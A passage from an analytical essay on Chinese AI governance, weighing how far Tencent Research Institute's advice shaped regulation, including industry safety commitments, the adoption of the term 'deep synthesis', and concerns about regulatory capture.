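- study dangers in newer systems such as AI agents and robots, and publish the findings.

This goes well beyond Si and Cao's advice on organisation and disclosure. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compares the Chinese text with the commitments that mostly Western developers made at the 2024 Seoul summit. The Seoul signatories agreed to set red lines for severe risks and plan what to do if a model crossed them. The Chinese commitments mention "realistic safety risk baselines" but, like Si and Cao's essay, do not focus on such thresholds. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive while the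 government was trying to show that it welcomed AI.

Tencent promises "safety red lines" in its own responsible AI principles. The five principles state that AI should serve humanity and that Tencent will manage risks such as privacy violations and misuse, identify hazards from research through to operation, explain AI's limits to users, and work with industry on standards. They do not define the red lines, so an outsider cannot tell whether a product has crossed one, and they do not mention an outside auditor.

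The industry commitments have had some follow-up. CAICT, the ministry think tank, asked signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on matters such as their safety teams and the datasets they use for testing. It also encouraged them to share methods for evaluating risk, and cited the safety policies of OpenAI and Anthropic as references. In July 2025, CAICT and other institutions released an expanded version of the commitments. According to ITHome's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025), it added frontier risks and international cooperation. CAICT planned to promote the new version through disclosure and testing. These steps put some pressure on companies, but the commitments have no binding enforcement measures.

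Xu Wei and Zhang Limei warn against relying on companies' own assessments, because a company knows more than the regulator about its technology and can use that advantage to shape the standards it must meet, a problem economists call regulatory capture. They suggest that independent professionals audit compliance and that industry associations and the public take part in oversight, which would require more of Tencent than publishing principles does.

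### How far Tencent's interest explains the advice

The 2020 report served Tencent's interests. The company wanted to use synthetic media, and its research arm advised governments to be patient and proposed a less alarming name, "deep synthesis". Sheehan nevertheless considers the report well researched, and agrees that the name was more appropriate for AI-generated content in general.

Scholars who do not work for technology companies have reached conclusions similar to the Institute's. Yao recommends "moving fast in small steps", and a Wuhan University report for the World Internet Conference discusses an "agile and inclusive transformation" of AI governance. This suggests that the argument can persuade people outside Tencent. It does not rule out bias at the Institute, because universities and companies may share the state's desire for a stronger AI industry, and Tencent sponsors some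 of the conferences where they meet.

It is not even clear that Tencent should oppose a general law. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, a model law that Zhang and Yang drafted with other scholars, would make developers, providers and users liable for misuse in various scenarios. But it would also let developers train models on copyrighted material in most cases, and would protect intellectual property in work made with AI's help. A large developer might gladly accept the liability rules in exchange for these provisions. The human-like AI measures, by contrast, are targeted and could restrict a profitable product.

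A better test of the Institute's independence would be whether it gives advice that goes against Tencent's interests. If it argued for compulsory outside audits of large models, or for stricter rules on games and social media than regulators had proposed, its support for lighter rules elsewhere would be more convincing.

### What would count as influence

The term "deep synthesis" is the best evidence that the Institute affected Chinese law. It had never appeared in Chinese state media before the 2020 report. That December, the Communist Party's Central Committee still used "deepfakes" when it called for regulation. In January 2022, the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules on "deep synthesis".

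The sequence is striking, but Sheehan could not establish how the term reached the drafters. Tencent's government relations staff may have promoted it, or officials may have picked it up from the wider policy debate. Regulators did not adopt the caution that came with it. They used a broad definition that included generated text and enhanced images, whereas officials had earlier been concerned mainly with face-swapping. If the report contributed to the broader definition, it may have brought more of Tencent's business under regulation.

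There is firmer evidence about the origin of the protections for delivery workers. People who advised on the drafting told Sheehan that the magazine article and the public reaction had prompted the clauses. During consultations on the same rules, one expert pointed to New York City's directory of the algorithms its agencies use. This shows that the idea was raised with the people writing the rules, though it does not prove that China copied the directory for its own registry.

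For the Institute, comparable evidence would be a drafter's account of using one of its reports, a consultation record that names its researchers, or a clause that appeared in its work before appearing in successive official drafts. Such evidence is hard to obtain. The Cyberspace Administration may consult more than a hundred experts on a single regulation, and it does not always publish their names. The Berggruen Institute, in its profile of Cao, credits his industry reports with having "shaped discussion" in government, industry and academia, but this is a much weaker claim than saying they shaped a law.

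Companies can also exert influence without asking for a particular clause. Zhou Yijiang (2025), in *超越游说* ("Beyond Lobbying"), argues that American technology companies affected the EU's AI rules partly by redefining the relationship between regulation and innovation. The Institute similarly tried to move attention from deepfakes to the uses of synthetic media. Such influence is harder to detect than lobbying and easier to infer by mistake. For example, China's preference for small, frequent rules matches the Institute's call for patience, but Xue Lan, who helped develop agile governance and chairs the national expert committee, is at least as plausible a source.
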